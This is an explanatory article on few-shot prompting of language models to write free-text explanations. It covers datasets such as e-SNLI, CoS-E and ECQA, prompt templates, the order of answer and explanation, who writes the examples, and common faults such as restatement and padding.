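# Few-Shot Prompting for Free-Text Explanations: How It Works and How It Fails

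## What a free-text explanation is, and how a model can write one without training

A free-text explanation is one or more ordinary sentences that give the reason an input gets a certain answer. In the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing began to collect such explanations from people and train language models to imitate them. Around 2021, an easier method emerged that requires no further training. A researcher puts a few worked examples into the input of a large pretrained model, and the model continues the pattern with its own explanation.

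In a typical item, a caption describes a dark-haired man with a watch and an oven mitt who is about to cook some meat in the kitchen. The task is to decide whether it follows that "A man is cooking something to eat," and the dataset's answer is yes. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, explained, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." A paid annotator had written a longer explanation, pointing out that meat is a food, that people cook it in kitchens, and that an oven mitt implies hot utensils. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) showed both explanations to three crowdworkers, and two preferred GPT-3's.

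### Sentences and highlighted words

The main alternative to free text is the highlight, a selection of words from the input that supports the answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, compares the two using a caption about a race dog running on a track, which contradicts the claim that the dog runs around his yard. A highlight can mark words such as "track" and "yard" but can't explain how they are related. The free-text explanation does so by adding a fact that is not in the input: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

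Highlighting words in the input can't explain an answer that depends on missing information. For example, if a caption mentions a shirtless man in white shorts and the claim is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk, the right answer is that the caption doesn't settle whether the claim is true. No word in the caption can be highlighted to show what is missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović make the same point about comments that contain no personal attack.

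Highlights have one advantage: a researcher can test them directly by deleting the highlighted words from the input and checking whether the model's answer changes. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a free-text explanation can't be tested this directly, because its words were never in the input.

### Two tasks and three datasets

Most of the experiments on prompted explanations use two tasks. One is *natural language inference*, the source of the cooking man and race dog examples, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means the two conflict, and *neutral* means the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The standard dataset is Stanford's SNLI. According to *NILE* (2020), SNLI's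 builders took existing image captions as premises and asked crowdworkers to write one hypothesis for each label, which gave a balanced set of about 570,000 pairs. A later dataset, e-SNLI, adds human explanations to these pairs. Its annotators highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a sentence using them.

The other task is answering multiple-choice commonsense questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset. One question is "What is the result of applying for job?", with the options anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep, and being employed. The correct answer is being employed. Two datasets provide explanations for these answers. The first was CoS-E, whose larger version covers 10,962 questions. Its explanation for the job question is "being employed applying for job", which is not a grammatical sentence. ECQA was a later attempt to fix CoS-E's quality problems and covers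 the same number of questions. Its explanations are longer because annotators explained both why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. For the job question, ECQA's explanation is that an interview follows the application and leads to employment, and that the other options may not result.

### What prompting replaced

Before prompting, the usual way to get explanations from a model was to train it on human ones. In *WT5?!*, the clearest example, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) took T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on labelled items. When the word "explain" came before a film review, the target output was the label followed by a reason, for instance "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The results were the best of their time.

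The weak point of fine-tuning was the supply of explanations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, says that fine-tuning for a new task typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Explanations cost more to collect than labels, because somebody has to write each one, and they are harder to check. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), who built CoS-E and described it in *Explain Yourself!*, used one annotator per question. Their software rejected explanations that were under four words or that just copied the question or an option, and they sent some formulaic ones back for rewriting. A good deal of nonsense still got through. For a question about a girl who thinks boys have "cooties", the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed", apparently a scrap of text about a film of that name. Wiegreffe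 and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" attached to 529 different CoS-E questions, nearly one in twenty.

Narang and colleagues measured the quality of the human explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E. Five crowdworkers rated each of 100 explanations from each dataset, and an explanation counted as good if most of the five said that it supported the label. By this measure, 78% of the human explanations in e-SNLI were good, compared with 16% in CoS-E. Their largest trained model scored 90% on e-SNLI and 30% on CoS-E, better than the human explanations it was trained on, though 30% is still poor.

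The case against training is a little weaker than these figures suggest. Narang and colleagues removed nearly all the explanations from the training data while keeping the labels, and found that on CoS-E 100 explanations worked about as well as the full set. A researcher in 2020 could therefore have managed with few explanations, but would still have needed a large labelled dataset and a separate round of training for every task, neither of which prompting requires.

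### How a prompted model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, so that the tokens that really do come next in a huge body of text get high probabilities. To produce new text, a program picks one token from the model's output, adds it to the input and runs the model again, until a special end token appears. If the prompt is $c$ and the explanation consists of tokens $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the probability of the whole explanation is the product of the steps:

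$$p(e \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(e_i \mid c, e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1}).$$

This loop has stayed the same since 2020, although the models have changed greatly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the established way to build language models.

*Few-shot prompting* uses the loop by placing solved examples of a task before an unsolved one in the input. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, between 10 and 100 solved examples. The most likely continuation is a solution in the same format. The model's parameters do not change, and the examples affect the output only as part of the input. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining. *Zero-shot* prompting gives an instruction and no examples.

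To get explanations from GPT-3, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it prompts containing 8 to 24 examples, each with an item, its correct answer and a written explanation. The prompt ended with a new item, its answer and the word "why?". In one case the premise was that a dog carries an object in the snow, the hypothesis was that a dog is asleep in its dog house, and the answer was "false". GPT-3 continued, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep." The whole experiment used a pool of 115 examples, whereas the e-SNLI dataset has more than half a million. "Without training" here means without training on explanations for the task at hand, since the pretraining text presumably contained many explanations.

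The explanation also depends on how the program picks each token. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same explanation every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give different explanations. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the most probable explanation overall, since a less probable first word can lead to a much more probable sentence, but it usually comes close. Wiegreffe and colleagues generated one greedy and four sampled explanations for each item, and GPT-3 assigned one of the four a higher probability than the greedy one for only 2.8% of the commonsense questions and 3.6% of the SNLI pairs.

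The GPT-3 used in these experiments was trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the examples had to show it what was wanted. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that later tuning on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance, where the prompt contains no examples. Current assistants will explain an answer when asked, and examples in a prompt now serve more to set the explanation's length and style than to elicit one.

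### Justifying a supplied answer and explaining a prediction

In the dog example, the prompt included the answer to whether the dog was asleep, and GPT-3 only had to justify it. This is a *label-conditioned* explanation. It differs from an explanation a model writes for its own prediction, though the two can have identical wording.

With $x$ for the item, $y^*$ for an answer supplied in the prompt, $\hat{y}$ for the model's own answer and $e$ for the explanation, the possible arrangements are:

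- label-conditioned: the model writes $e$ given $x$ and $y^*$;
- *predict-then-explain*: the model gives $\hat{y}$ from $x$, then writes $e$ given $x$ and $\hat{y}$;
- *explain-then-predict*: the model writes $e$ from $x$, then gives $\hat{y}$ from $x$ and $e$.

The explanation can contribute to the answer in explain-then-predict, but not in predict-then-explain, where the model writes the answer first. Rajani and colleagues called the explanation-first order "reasoning" and the answer-first order "rationalization". They trained one model to write explanations without seeing the answer, passed these to another model that chose among the options, and reached 64.7% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier system.

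Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the model the answer to keep their human evaluation fair. In pilot studies, they found it hard not to mark an explanation down when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Other researchers avoid this problem by scoring only the items that the model answers correctly, but those items are likely to be easier, which may make the model look better than it is. When the answer is supplied, however, the results reveal little about the model's own decisions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could justify the correct answer about equally well whether or not it would have chosen that answer itself.

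Published work often blurs the distinction. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents its method as a way to explain "black-box predictions", and the prompt in its opening illustration begins "Why did you predict". But its template takes the answer from the dataset. For a question about putting elephants in the fridge, the template ends with "The answer is no because", and the model completes the sentence. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) studied models that produce both the answer and the reason, but scored explanations only when the answer was right. Scores from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

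### What makes an explanation good

An explanation is *sufficient for a reader* if it contains enough relevant evidence to show a person why the answer follows. Researchers who study highlights often use "sufficient" in another sense, in which an explanation is *sufficient for the output* if it contains enough information to determine what the model would answer. The statement "the label is entailment" is sufficient for the output but not for a reader, because it gives no evidence. An explanation is *concise* if it leaves out repetition and unnecessary evidence.

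*Factuality* means that the statements in the explanation are true or, where there is a given text, that the text supports them. Fluent content that fails this test is a *hallucination*. *Consistency* means that the stated answer follows logically from the explanation.

*Plausibility* is how well people think the explanation justifies the answer. Marasović and colleagues asked annotators to judge this with one of four replies, from "yes" to "no", scored 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. On a scale of 100, GPT-3's explanations averaged 51 and human ones 76. *Acceptability* is a single yes-or-no judgment of the explanation as a whole. *Faithfulness* means that the explanation identifies the factors that produced the model's answer. This is hard to test, so a separate section covers it.

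These properties come apart easily. Suppose that a model labels the cooking item "entailment" and offers one of the following reasons:

| Explanation | What is right with it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A man is cooking something to eat because he is cooking something to eat. | Consistent with the label | Not sufficient for a reader: it repeats the claim |
| He has dark hair, a watch and an oven mitt, and he is about to cook meat, which is food. | Factual and sufficient for a reader | Not concise: the hair and the watch do no work |
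| Nobody can eat meat raw, so anyone who cooks meat is making food. | Consistent with the label | Not factual: people do eat raw meat |
| He is only about to cook, so he may not have started. | Factual and concise | Not consistent: it points to "neutral" |
| Both sentences contain "man" and a form of "cook". | Faithful, if word overlap drove the answer | Not plausible as a justification |

The fourth row is less contrived than it looks, because the premise includes the words "about to cook" and a careful reader could dispute the dataset's label. GPT-3's actual sentence about cooking and food is true, short and persuasive. But the prompt supplied the label, so the sentence is not evidence of how GPT-3 would have chosen a label itself.

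Human ratings of explanations are similarly loose. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked annotators to score explanations on several properties and then judge whether each was acceptable overall. Acceptability had a correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label, 0.17 with factuality and only 0.05 with new information, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Annotators may therefore accept an explanation that is false or adds no new information.

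Raters also disagree with each other. Papers usually report their agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, so a small difference between two average scores deserves little weight.

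## Writing the prompt and choosing the examples

To get an explanation for a new item, a researcher first has to turn the item into text that the model can continue. The *template* is the fixed wording that does this, with slots for the item and, where there is one, the answer. Li and colleagues write the procedure as one function inside another. With $x$ for the item, $y^*$ for the supplied answer and $e$ for the explanation, as before, it is

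$$e = \mathrm{PLM}(S(x, y^*)),$$

where $S$ is the template and PLM is the pretrained language model. Their template for a question consists of "The question is", the question, "The answer is", the answer, and "because". It produced the earlier prompt about elephants in the fridge, which ends with "The answer is no because".

This is a zero-shot prompt, and it has no instruction either. Only the word "because" makes a reason the likely continuation. But ordinary text contains reasons of every length and quality, so the word leaves a lot open, including how long the explanation should be and whether it should add anything to the question. Solved examples narrow this down. If $I$ is an instruction and $\oplus$ means placing one text after another, a few-shot prompt with $k$ examples is

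$$c = I \oplus S(x_1, y_1) \oplus e_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus S(x_k, y_k) \oplus e_k \oplus S(x, y^*).$$

The template appears $k$ times with an explanation after it and once, at the end, without.

### A few-shot prompt, line by line

Wiegreffe and colleagues used the following layout for SNLI. The table shows the instruction, one solved example, and a last item with no explanation, which is the sleeping dog example from the previous section.

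| Text in the prompt | What it does |
|---|---|
| Let's explain classification decisions. | Names the task, once, at the top |
| A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane. | Gives the premise of a solved example |
| question: A person is outdoors, on a horse. | Gives the hypothesis and marks it as the thing to decide |
| true, false, or neither? true | Lists the possible answers, then gives the correct one |
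| why? Horse riding is an activity almost always done outdoors. | Cues the explanation, then begins it (a further sentence adds that a plane is probably outdoors too) |
| A line of three hash signs | Separates this example from the next |
| A dog carries an object in the snow. | Gives the premise of the new item |
| question: A dog is asleep in its dog house. | Gives the new hypothesis |
| true, false, or neither? false | Supplies the answer to justify |
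| why? | Ends the prompt where an explanation should begin |

The instruction probably has less effect than it seems to, since this GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions. An explanation is likely after the last "why?" because one has followed every earlier "why?". The separator shows where one item stops and another starts, so that the model doesn't mix the horse into the question about the dog. Because the separator follows every example explanation, the model also tends to produce it after its own, so a program can cut the output there.

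In the SNLI prompt, "true", "false" and "neither" stand for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried at most ten layouts, using 15 training items, and found that SNLI worked best as a question and answer. The CommonsenseQA prompt is similar, except that the five options follow the question and the correct one is on its own line.

The supplied "false" makes this a label-conditioned prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested what GPT-3 would have answered on its own by removing "why?" and the explanations and letting the model fill in the answer. It got 46% of the SNLI items right, compared with 33% for guessing, and 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items, compared with 20%. So for about half of the items, the prompt made GPT-3 justify an answer it would not have given.

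Even a carefully written prompt can contain mistakes. In another of the printed examples, the premise is that a red truck is behind some horses, the hypothesis is that the horses are growing suspicious of the speaker's apples, and the answer is "false". The explanation given is that a red truck doesn't imply apples or suspicion, which supports the answer "neither" instead.

### How many examples, and in what order

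GPT-3's interface accepted at most 2,049 tokens, so longer explanations left room for fewer examples. A prompt could hold 24 examples of about 85 tokens each when the explanations came from CoS-E, e-SNLI or the researchers themselves, but only 16 with ECQA's longer explanations. Current models accept prompts a hundred or more times as long, so length is rarely the constraint today.

For each test item, Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the number of examples at random rather than searching for the best number, then drew that many from their pool and shuffled them. They chose from 8, 16 and 24 for CommonsenseQA (8 and 16 with ECQA's explanations) and from 12, 18 and 24 for SNLI. The SNLI numbers are multiples of three so that each of the three labels gets an equal share of the examples. Each CommonsenseQA question has its own answer options, so they shuffled the options instead of balancing labels.

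They took this trouble because earlier researchers had found that few-shot results depend heavily on the choice, number and order of examples, and that an unbalanced prompt can bias a model towards one label. This bias matters less in a label-conditioned prompt, which already gives the model the label. Balance probably still helps, because different labels call for different kinds of explanation. An explanation for "neither" describes what the premise leaves open, while one for "false" points to a conflict, so a prompt with no "neither" examples doesn't show the model how to explain that label.

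Averaging over random prompts gives a fair estimate of how well an ordinary prompt works. It also avoids searching for the best prompt over thousands of labelled items, which would defeat the purpose of a technique that is supposed to need only a few. However, it means the experiment can't show whether 24 examples produce better explanations than 8.

### Tags and the wording of the question

Marasović and colleagues ran the most extensive search for a good template, aiming for a model that gives both an answer and a reason. Their evidence on prompting is indirect because they also fine-tuned the models. For each template, they fine-tuned a small model (about 200 million parameters) on 48 examples and tested it on 350 others, repeating this over 60 random splits of the data. The model was either T5 or UnifiedQA, which is T5 with extra training on many question-answering datasets.

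They varied the form of the question, whether each part of the input had a *tag* (a short name in front of it, such as "premise:" or "hypothesis:"), and whether the input listed the possible answers. An "Is...?" question takes yes, no or maybe as its answer, while a "What is...?" question takes the label itself. UnifiedQA's accuracy on e-SNLI, in per cent, was as follows.

| Question form | No tags | Tags | Tags and listed answers |
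|---|---|---|---|
| "Is...?" | 47.5 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| "What is...?" | 40.7 | 75.0 | 69.3 |

With the "What is...?" form, tags raised accuracy from 40.7%, not far above chance, to 75.0%. This is probably because entailment runs in one direction. A man cooking meat is cooking something to eat, but the reverse isn't always true, so a model that can't tell the premise from the hypothesis can't do the task reliably. Results on other datasets fit this explanation. In ComVE, where the model has to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences, tags raised accuracy with the same form from 50.6% to 67.3%. Tags made almost no difference in SBIC (67.3% and 67.5%), where the input is a single social media post that may be offensive, so the model doesn't have to tell two sentences apart. T5 also improved with tags on e-SNLI, from 60.7% to 77.9%.

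These gains are in the answers and not obviously in the explanations. Marasović and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure, to score how close each explanation was in meaning to the human one. They gave zero to any explanation of a wrong answer. On e-SNLI, adding tags raised the average score from 36.5 to 67.5. But dividing each average by the corresponding accuracy gives the average score for explanations of correct answers, which was about 90 out of 100 with or without tags.

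A fine-tuned model can learn a template from 48 examples because training changes its parameters, but a prompted model has the template only in its input. So the finding that listing the possible answers lowers accuracy may not hold for a model that has no other way to learn what they are. Marasović and colleagues did not repeat the search on GPT-3 because evaluating a single prompt cost them $1,050. Their GPT-3 template for e-SNLI used the "Is...?" form, which had done worse on the smaller models when the input had tags.

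The best e-SNLI result in the search, 79.2%, came from a template that copied the format of a similar task in T5's pretraining. It begins "explain nli hypothesis:", then gives the hypothesis, the word "premise:" and the premise. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) still uses this template to fine-tune T5. For OLMo-7B, a newer model, the same study uses an instruction and a response in JSON, whose named fields make the label and the explanation easy to extract.

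### Where the explanation goes

When the model has to give its own answer, the solved examples also show it whether to explain first or answer first. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) compared explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain prompts with few-shot prompts that contain no explanations. In one example, the premise is that a person in black is bowling, and the hypothesis is that the person is a girl. The explain-then-predict version reads "Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither." The predict-then-explain version reads "Neither, because not every person is a girl."

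They used three tasks with 250 test items each. The first was e-SNLI. The second, SYNTH, is an artificial reading task in which the context contains sentences such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", and the question is who hangs out with a student. The third was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added. They filled the prompt nearly to the length limit, which allowed 32 examples for e-SNLI, 16 for SYNTH and 6 for HotpotQA. The models were OPT, an openly available model with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's original GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002.

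The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each cell shows the result without explanations, then with explain-then-predict, then with predict-then-explain.

| Model | SYNTH | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
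| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

(The paper's running text gives InstructGPT's gain on HotpotQA as 56.8 to 59.4. In the results table those are the e-SNLI figures for predict-then-explain, and the HotpotQA gain is 53.2 to 58.2.)

Neither order was consistently better for the three older models. Explain-then-predict was the best option for all three on HotpotQA and the worst for all three on e-SNLI, where it lowered InstructGPT's score by 15 points. Text-davinci-002, by contrast, improved on all three tasks with explain-then-predict, by 14.9, 4.7 and 6.5 points, while predict-then-explain helped it only on SYNTH. The e-SNLI gain is uncertain because the result varied with the choice of examples (a standard deviation of 7.6 points over three sets). Ye and Durrett did not know what made this model different, since OpenAI had not published how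 it was trained.

Predict-then-explain can change accuracy even though the model answers before it explains. The explanations in the solved examples are part of the input, so they can affect the answer to the new item, even if that item's own explanation can't.

Label-conditioned prompts don't belong in this comparison because they supply the answer, leaving no accuracy to measure. They suit someone who has a dataset of correct answers and wants reasons to go with them. Anyone who wants to know what the model itself would answer needs one of the other two orders, and with current models the order is easy to set without examples. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt for answering questions about a passage that requires JSON output with a "reasoning" field before an "answer" field, so the model explains before it predicts. The order had only a modest effect on length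 there, with Llama-3-8B's explanations averaging 31 words before the answer and 26 after it.

### Who writes the examples

The explanations in the examples are the one part of the prompt that a researcher can improve simply by writing better. To test how much this matters, Wiegreffe and colleagues first built prompts from explanations crowdworkers had written for the three datasets. They then replaced all 115 explanations with their own and ran GPT-3 again on the same test items.

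The printed examples show how the datasets' explanations differ from the ones the researchers wrote. One question says that a cat can't talk and asks what it can do instead, and the answer is "meow". CoS-E's explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", while the researchers wrote that a cat can meow as a way to vocalize. In one e-SNLI item, a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down plane, and the hypothesis is that the person is training the horse for a competition. The crowdworker's explanation, that the person is not necessarily training his horse, does little more than negate the hypothesis. The researchers wrote that the jump could be part of a training routine, but that the ride might also be just for pleasure.

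For each dataset, three annotators compared GPT-3's two outputs on 250 items and chose the better explanation or called a tie. They preferred the output from the researchers' examples in every case:

- CoS-E: 79.6% to 6.9%
- ECQA: 74.7% to 15.9%
- e-SNLI: 42.4% to 30.8%

The remaining judgments were ties. The e-SNLI result is by far the closest, with 26.8% ties, perhaps because e-SNLI's explanations were usable to begin with. The ECQA result is more surprising, since its explanations are fuller than CoS-E's. But the interface hid the wrong options from the annotators, so the parts of the explanations about those options were of no use to them.

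The same kind of comparison, with the same numbers of items and annotators, set GPT-3's explanations against the datasets' own human ones.

| Dataset | Who wrote the examples | GPT-3 preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 44.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 34.4% | 12.9% | 52.7% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
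| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 24.8% | 11.6% | 63.6% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

When the prompt used crowd-written examples, people clearly preferred the human explanations in ECQA and e-SNLI to GPT-3's. With the researchers' examples, they preferred GPT-3's explanations about as often as the human ones on ECQA, and the gap narrowed on e-SNLI. Changing the examples raised the preference for GPT-3's explanations by 11 to 34 percentage points, with no change to the model. GPT-3 did less well when people rated separate qualities of the explanations, which the next section covers.

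These comparisons with human-written explanations call for some caution, because hiding the wrong options probably hurt ECQA's explanations here too, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge. CoS-E's explanations are also easy to beat. GPT-3 beat them even when they were the examples in its prompt, so the model doesn't simply reproduce the quality of its examples.

GPT-3 does reproduce some of the faults in its examples. With CoS-E examples, it sometimes wrote "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. That sentence appears in nearly one in twenty CoS-E explanations, so a random pool of 115 would contain five or six copies on average, and a prompt with two of them presents the sentence as a normal answer to "why?". Reading through a few dozen examples is enough to prevent this, and is far easier than cleaning a dataset of 10,962.

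### Examples written by a model

Writing good explanations takes time and, in a field like medicine, requires an expert. A model could write them instead. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions with their correct answers and had it explain each answer. They discarded any explanation that did not lead the model to the correct answer. Then they put five of the remaining explanations in a prompt as solved examples and tested the same model on new questions.

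| Explanations in the examples | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| Human-written | 53.1% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 53.2% | 57.5% | 58.5% |

MedMCQA and MedQA consist of medical exam questions, and StrategyQA tests commonsense reasoning. The model's own explanations did as well as the human ones on MedMCQA and about two points better on the other two. When Zhao and colleagues had the model write five different explanations for each example and picked one at random, accuracy rose a little, to 56.6%, 59.6% and 59.7%.

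They suggest that a model works best with examples that resemble the text it was trained on, and that its own writing is the closest match. Some of their other results support this. Five models wrote explanations for themselves and for one another, and four did best with their own. Llama2-7B, the weakest of the five, scored 30.6% with its own explanations and 18.1% with GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model.

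There is less reason to prefer self-written examples with more recent models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested six-example prompts on four instruction-tuned models: GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B. The examples were questions that the model had got wrong in a zero-shot test. Average accuracy on the two datasets with human explanations was as follows.

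| Prompt | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| Examples without explanations | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| With the model's own explanations | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| With human explanations | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| With o3-mini's explanations | 78.0% | 60.8% |

The models' own explanations scored two points lower than the human ones on ECQA and one and a half points lower on e-SNLI. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so the models' explanations still seem about as good. On these two datasets, no kind of explanation raised accuracy by a full point over examples without explanations, and several lowered it. Explanations helped much more on some other tasks, such as working out whether a logical expression is true, where accuracy rose from 67.1% without explanations to 87.7% with self-written ones and 91.6%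 with o3-mini's.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the content of an example explanation matters. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write explanations for randomly chosen wrong answers and used those as examples, and accuracy fell by less than one point on every dataset. Dhaini and colleagues found that explanations of the correct answer worked better on average than explanations of the model's own mistakes. They also swapped explanations between examples, so that each question had another question's explanation. Compared with matched explanations selected by an automatic score, this lowered e-SNLI accuracy by 5 to 16 points, depending on who had written the explanations, and ECQA accuracy by 0 to 12 points. The two studies' findings may be compatible, because an explanation of a wrong answer is still about its question and still shows how to get from a question to an answer,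 which a swapped explanation does not.

A machine-written explanation can be the better choice even when it is worse than a human one, because it takes less work to produce. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that a prompt with one example did better with a human explanation than with a generated one. But generated explanations made it practical to use five examples, and that prompt did best.

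These results show that a model's own explanations can replace human ones in a prompt without much loss of answer accuracy. The results are all for answer accuracy, so they don't establish whether the explanations the model then writes are as good to read.

### Whether current models still need examples

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends zero-shot prompts for familiar tasks with a clearly specified output. It warns that these prompts fail when the format is new, when the labels are specific to one field, or when the task is too ambiguous for the model to infer what the user wants.

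Results in mathematics are similar. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a range of open models on word problems and competition problems. *Chain of thought* means step-by-step reasoning before an answer, so these prompts closely resemble explain-then-predict. In most settings, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones did at least as well with just an instruction to reason step by step as with eight worked examples. Examples written by stronger models helped little more. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples.

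Part of the apparent benefit of examples came from a scoring error. The usual program took the last number in the output as the answer, although the instruction was to put the answer in a box. Models without examples often lost marks for following the instruction, while models with examples copied a closing phrase that the program could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the advantage of examples on strong models disappeared. The examples had mainly supplied the format. Under the original scoring, they kept some of their benefit even when Cheng and colleagues replaced the question and the working with "xxx" and left the phrase "So the answer is" in place.

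Examples also set the length of the output, at least for small models. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model trained on controlled data and tests it on school arithmetic with three worked examples. The example questions stayed the same, but the working ranged from bare equations (99 characters on average) to full prose (374 characters), and one version had no working. The model's output length changed to match, but only the prose examples raised its accuracy above zero-shot, and the other styles lowered it.

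Unlike those two studies, *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the explanations themselves. Four instruction-tuned models wrote explanations for 840 e-SNLI items and 750 health claims, once from an instruction alone and once with four human-written examples added. With the examples, ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with human explanations on a scale from 0 to 1, rose on e-SNLI for all four models, for instance from 0.333 to 0.366 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.277 to 0.316 for Llama3-70B. It hardly changed on the health claims.

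They also had a language model grade the explanations for clarity, coherence and structure. On e-SNLI, adding examples slightly lowered the grade for three of the four models (GPT-4o-mini went from 0.176 to 0.174) and slightly raised it for the fourth. Examples raised scores on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles a collection of human ones, for three of the four models on both datasets. The examples therefore generally made the explanations more like the human ones in wording and style without improving their grades.

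This is good evidence that a current model doesn't need examples to produce a competent explanation, but weaker evidence that examples can't improve one. The grader was a language model, not a group of readers, and the four e-SNLI examples were the kind crowdworkers wrote for the dataset. Examples of that kind gave GPT-3 its worse explanations in 2021, and Dhaini and colleagues did not test carefully written ones.

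## Missing evidence and padding in the first output

The first explanation a model writes may leave out evidence the reader needs or surround it with unnecessary text. Both faults are common in *single-pass* explanations, which come from one prompt with no selection or revision afterwards. They are hard to fix together because the easiest way to supply missing evidence is to write more, which can also add padding.

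In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) argue that an explanation has to be both sufficient and concise because readers can take in only so much at once. An event usually has a long chain of causes, and a model has to pick out the few that matter, as a person does when explaining it.

### Judging one explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed order of questions that also works as a procedure for judging a single explanation. The annotators first saw the explanation without the item it explained, and said whether it was true and whether it was grammatical. They then saw the item and its answer, and went through these steps:

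1. Does the explanation provide facts, information or reasoning that the question and answer don't already contain? If not, it is a restatement, and the next two questions don't apply.
2. Is the new material relevant to justifying the answer? If not, the evidence is still missing, however long the explanation is.
3. Is there too little information to justify the answer, enough, or too much?
4. Is the explanation acceptable overall?

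Earlier evaluations tended to combine the first three steps into one rating of "informativeness". Wiegreffe and colleagues separated them because a restatement can be true but useless, and a single rating doesn't show which fault an explanation has.

One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person's bladder is immediately after peeing, and the answer is "empty". With eight solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 wrote the explanation "After peeing, the bladder is empty." This is true and grammatical, but it only restates the question and answer. The explanation would have passed the first step if it had added that urinating drains the bladder.

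Li and colleagues give an example of the opposite fault, padding. The question asks what helps someone be a good teacher, and the answer is "interested students". Their model, OPT-13B, is a smaller version of the OPT model from the previous section. It wrote that interested students are the ones who will be learning, that "I am an old teacher" who will be motivated by students who take an active part, and that interested students give teachers confidence and support. The points about motivation and confidence are new and relevant, and together they are enough to support the answer. The mention of an old teacher is padding, and so is the remark about who will be learning, which doesn't explain how the teacher gets better.

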